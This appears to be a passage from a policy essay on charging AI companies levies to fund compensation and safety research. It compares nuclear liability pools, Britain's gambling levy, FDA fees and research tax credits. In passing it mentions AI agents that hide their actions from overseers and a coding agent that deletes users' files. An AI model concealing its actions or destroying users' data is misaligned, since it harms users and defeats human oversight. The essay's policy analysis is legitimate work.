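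Nuclear power has the same difficulty, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with it by pooling liability among reactor owners. Plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for damage outside the site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors pay into a second layer, which brings the total available to about $16.1 billion (American Nuclear Society). They make these payments only after an accident, so no money builds up as it has in the vaccine and oil funds.

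Each reactor can be charged at most $24.7 million a year. With 95 reactors, that is about $2.3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the whole second layer would take six to seven years. Congress would decide what to do about damages above the liability limit, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. These arrangements are untested because no accident, including the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, has gone beyond the first layer.

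Pooling gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants, but little reason to spend more on safety at its own. In a disaster that used up the pool, the premium for the reactor responsible would be about 1/95 of the second layer, the same as for every other reactor. The prospect of losing the plant is probably a better incentive than the premium. An AI pool would have far fewer members. Five developers sharing the same $15.6 billion would owe $3.1 billion each, perhaps just after the accident had wrecked the market for AI and their ability to borrow.

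### What the payment should buy

A private copying levy comes with permission to copy, but a levy to compensate people harmed by AI would not have to make the harmful conduct legal. OpenAI could pay into a compensation fund every year and still face prosecution for entering a government portal.

Existing funds vary in what they give the companies that pay into them. Vaccine manufacturers get protection from most lawsuits, and nuclear operators get a ceiling on what they owe. Paying the oil tax gives companies no immunity, though separate rules limit what many polluters must pay. The case for immunity is strong for vaccines because a vaccinated child also protects classmates, whom the manufacturer can't charge. Lawsuits might therefore drive out a product that is worth far more to society than to its maker. The case is much weaker for AI, where companies have raised enormous sums without that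 protection. A government might still grant immunity for particular uses, such as a diagnostic tool for rare diseases that no company would otherwise sell.

Companies may also come to see paying the levy as settling their responsibility for harm. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating in the law that paying the levy is no defence in court, and by letting the fund take over a victim's claim once it has compensated the victim.

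### Proposals for AI insurance and funds

The European Parliament raised most of these ideas early. In its 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. It also suggested that companies paying into a fund might get limited liability in return, roughly as nuclear operators do. Parliament was more cautious in a second resolution in 2020. It proposed strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with payments of up to €2 million for death or injury, but rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

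Academic proposals have concentrated on catastrophes. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear law and recommends limited strict liability for leading developers, backed by compulsory insurance. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against losses that no private insurer could cover, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. It is unclear whether a developer would answer honestly when one answer could change its own fee by hundreds of millions of dollars.

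Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead proposes charging developers for large risks through punitive damages in cases about small accidents. Suppose a developer's practices create $100 million a year in expected harm from disasters too big for anyone to compensate, and also cause 20 minor incidents a year. If courts added $5 million in punitive damages to each minor case, the developer would pay for all of that expected harm before any disaster happened. The Medicare breach, which did little direct damage, might be such a case. But judges would have to estimate the expected harm from disasters, and they know no more about it than insurers do.

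The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive was narrower. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and let them presume, under certain conditions, a link between a company's fault and what its system did. It included no fund or compulsory insurance. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

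Europeans harmed by AI will therefore rely on national law and on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts may presume some of this when the technology is too complex for victims to prove it. The directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public revenue, for cases where no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A levy on AI companies could fund such a scheme. The scheme could compensate a patient injured by a bankrupt developer's software, but not the pensioner, who lost only money, because the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data.

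## Using an AI charge to fund safety research

AI safety researchers look for ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, understand how they work and keep them under human control. A charge on AI companies could fund more of this research without anyone having to work out who had lost a job to AI or which system had injured someone.

### Why companies spend too little

Suppose a method for catching AI agents that hide their actions would cost $10 million to develop. It would save each of ten developers $3 million and spare the public $20 million in harm. The method would be worth $50 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so each would have a reason to wait for the others. A $1 million levy on each developer would cover the cost and leave them each $2 million better off.

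Economists call a published finding of this kind a public good because one company's use of it doesn't prevent others from using it, and it is hard to exclude anyone. A developer could keep the method secret, but then its competitors' customers would remain at risk.

AI companies pay for some safety research because customers don't want a coding agent that deletes their files. They probably underfund research more when it mainly helps other people or might delay a product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined which kinds of safety research AI companies were likely to do themselves, which helps governments and philanthropists see what is left to fund.

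*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes public grants as essential but suggests another source of money. If the law required developers to insure each other through a jointly owned insurer, they would in effect have to join a research venture, because the insurer would gain from fewer accidents. But an insurer has little reason to pay for research into speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products it covers.

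### Grants for future work

Most of the money from a private copying levy pays people for existing works. A safety levy would pay researchers for future work, much as the cultural funds of French collecting societies pay artists. A committee would have to choose among applications, and might choose badly, but it would not need a register of works or a survey of copying.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who should award the grants. Songwriters can argue that the money spent on cultural grants would otherwise have gone to them, so it makes sense for their collecting society to award it. Safety researchers have no such claim, and the companies that pay the charge have a strong interest in what the research finds.

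A published safety finding is as useful abroad as at home. Funding safety research therefore avoids the unfairness to foreigners that arises with cultural funds, but it gives each country a reason to let others pay for the research.

### Few proposals and small budgets

Few people have proposed a compulsory charge specifically for safety research. Safety research usually appears in a longer list of uses for the money, as in an opinion article in The Asset that also mentions electricity grids, worker training and mental health. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, go a little further. *Data taxation* proposes taxing training data, and *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* would use new taxes to fund non-profit safety research. Both proposals are also meant to slow AI development, which would reduce the revenue if it worked.

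Faivre and Cen argue more broadly for taxing AI to pay for public oversight, including evaluation tools, audits and incident reporting. They point to the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation in the United States.

New York has already passed a charge on AI developers, but the money will pay for an office that receives safety reports, not for a research programme. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers of the largest models to pay proportional shares of the cost of administering the law if they and their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

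The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) comes closer. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, charge large developers and licensed auditors to cover its costs. CAISI's duties would include research on the risks of advanced AI, so the fees could pay for some of it. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account that CAISI could use without a further vote in Congress. But the section that creates them would expire after three years, which is too short to fund many doctoral projects from start to finish.

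The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from the budget. By comparison, Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, out of at least $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, NIST. NIST asked for $73 million for 2027. In June 2026 a House committee approved a separate bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

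Companies also give money voluntarily, though not always for safety. Anthropic's $200 million research commitment, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, is for studying economic policies. In 2023, leading AI researchers urged companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*, 2023). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that leading developers agree to commit a share of their profits or research hours, but a share of profits would raise nothing from a loss-making company.

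### Britain's gambling levy

The closest working model is a British levy on gambling companies, which pays for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. It began on 6 April 2025. Before then, according to the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, companies' licences required them to contribute but let them choose how much. A company could therefore pay very little and leave the rest to its competitors.

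The government wanted every licensed company to pay its fair share, according to its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) also criticises the voluntary system as too close to the industry's view of gambling harm.

The government first proposed a rate of 1% for online gambling, 0.4% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1% for arcades, bingo and society lotteries, according to GamCare's *The Statutory Levy*. The percentages apply to what a company keeps after paying winnings, so an online bookmaker that took £100 million in bets and paid out £90 million would owe £100,000.

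The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Of this, 20% goes to research, 30% to prevention and 50% to treatment, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds much of the country's science, runs the main research programme. A health department office handles prevention in England, and the health service handles treatment.

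Research received £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy*. That is about 0.13% of the British gambling market, which the Gambling Commission values at £17.5 billion. The same share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $22 million, more than twice what CAISI could receive for all of fiscal year 2026.

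The levy has quickly produced institutions, but it is too early to judge the research or to say whether the levy has reduced harm. UKRI plans to run its programme from 2025 to 2030, and has completed three funding rounds, with two more open. In May 2026 four universities launched a research centre with levy money (University of Glasgow's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* (2026)).

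The change was harder for charities that had depended on the industry's donations. The government had to set up a short-term fund for them while it arranged permanent grants (Civil Society, *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*, 2026). LabourList complained in April that some independent charities could not get prevention money. By November the prevention fund for England included 40 charities and groups, seven of them new (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026).

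### When companies pay their regulator

Compulsory fees don't guarantee independence. American drug makers have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992. In return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions, and it renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than medicines it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it is evidence about deadlines, and a fee without a deadline might have done no harm. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which helped patients get medicines sooner. This suggests keeping an AI fee separate from any promise about how fast the regulator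 will work.

The number of firms paying the charge may matter too. The New York Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's AI office, already gets all its funding from charges on the firms it regulates. It regulates more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk displeasing any one of them. Only a few AI developers are large enough to pay for the AI office, and one of them could threaten to keep its models out of the state.

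### Credits for in-house research

A levy could give companies a credit for what they spend on their own safety research. This would support work on the newest models, which outsiders often cannot study. It would also reward companies for relabelling other work as safety research. For example, a company that already spends $100 million on making its chatbot more reliable could reclassify $40 million of that as safety research. With a 25% credit, it would save $10 million without doing anything new.

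The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a 25% tax credit with two safeguards. A company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, with redactions for security. Publication makes it harder to pass off ordinary product testing as research, but it may expose trade secrets, and a company could use the redactions to hide weak work.

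The spending rule stops a company from claiming for the same relabelled work every year. However, it also rewards uneven spending. Suppose the credit covers only the increase, and two companies each spent $100 million in the year before it began:

| Year | Steady company spends | Credit | Uneven company spends | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $5 million | $120 million | $5 million |
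| 2 | $120 million | none | $100 million | none |
| 3 | $120 million | none | $120 million | $5 million |
| 4 | $120 million | none | $100 million | none |

The company with uneven spending does $40 million less research but gets twice the credit. A fixed baseline, such as average spending before the law passed, would prevent this, but it would be of little use after a few years for a company that had grown tenfold.

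Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel also want to redirect research credits towards safety, partly because they see much existing work as "safety-washing" (TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025)). They would also penalize companies that break the rules and would redistribute the proceeds (Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*). If companies do present ordinary work as safety research, that is also a reason to doubt the credit. With a small levy, it is probably better to allow no deduction and accept that the fund will support less work inside companies.

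### Public money that replaces private money

A company that spends $50 million on safety research and pays a $20 million levy might cut its own research to $30 million. Total spending on safety research would then be unchanged, although the public fund might choose better projects and publish more. A law could forbid such cuts, but officials would again have to define safety research, and the rule would be hardest on companies that had spent generously before it passed. The fund could instead concentrate on research that companies would never do, but it would then have to turn down some very useful projects because a company might have paid for them.

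Matching grants are another way to keep private money coming. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would use revenue from government AI insurance to top up the projects that developers support, with a formula known as quadratic funding. If contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project that receives $1 million from a single developer gets no top-up. If ten developers give $100,000 each, the project receives $10 million in total, enough to pay for the detection method in the first example. If one of the ten drops out, it saves $100,000 but the project loses $1.9 million, so each has a good reason to stay in. The government would have to count a company and its subsidiaries as one contributor, because a developer could otherwise split $1 million among ten subsidiaries and collect a $9 million top-up.

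The formula favours research that many developers want, so it would not help fund a study that every developer would prefer not to see, such as one showing that a common safety test doesn't work.

### Who chooses the grants

Britain keeps the payers out of spending decisions. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that expert public bodies handle the spending and have their own policies on conflicts of interest (Parallel Parliament). The same rule would exclude more of the relevant experts in AI, because many of the people who understand the newest models work, or recently worked, for the companies that build them. A workable compromise would let them advise on whether a project is technically sound, but not vote on whether to fund it.

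Researchers also need access, which companies control. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would bar CAISI from publishing information that a company shared under the centre's general duties, unless the company agreed. Even an independently chosen project could therefore produce results that nobody outside CAISI may read. A stronger rule would require access and allow only narrow redactions, but companies might then share less of what they now share voluntarily.

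OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring an industry body modelled on the American organisation that oversees stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It could set technical standards quickly, but if it also awarded the research money, the companies paying the charge would influence who receives it, a power that Britain has just taken away from gambling companies.

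### Research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more powerful. Training a model to reliably follow instructions prevents certain accidents but also makes the model much easier to sell. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. Public or non-profit status alone does not prevent harmful research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky work.

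Lowering the cost of safety work doesn't always make products safer either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance while racing to be first. In that model, subsidies for the more careful developers do not reliably improve safety when their competitors are nearly as careful. A levy on computing would raise the price of computing power, but in the model this makes AI safer only if spending on safety affects safety more than spending on performance does.

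A fund could have reviewers assess each project's likely effect on capabilities before it awards a grant, and again before publication. These reviews would slow the work and keep some findings from the smaller developers that need them most. The reviewers would often disagree, since nobody can reliably predict what a new technique will lead to. It seems reasonable to reserve the second review for the few projects that look dangerous in the first.

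### A budget that grows with the industry

A percentage levy raises more when the industry earns more. If British prevention work cut all forms of gambling by a tenth, the levy would raise about £12 million less a year. Researchers who depend on an AI levy would similarly lose funding if they persuaded a government to restrict AI.

Fast growth would also cause problems. If AI revenue rose fivefold in two years, the fund would too, but universities could not train five times as many researchers in that time, so some of the money would go to weak projects. If revenue crashed, good projects would lose their funding halfway through.

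New York's method avoids both problems by starting with the cost of the work and dividing it among the companies. But someone must set the budget, and the companies will lobby to keep it low. If one large developer fails, the others must also pay its share. A fund could instead keep a percentage levy and save the surplus from good years, with a cap on how much it holds. Without a cap, it could build up far more than it needs, as the American vaccine fund has.
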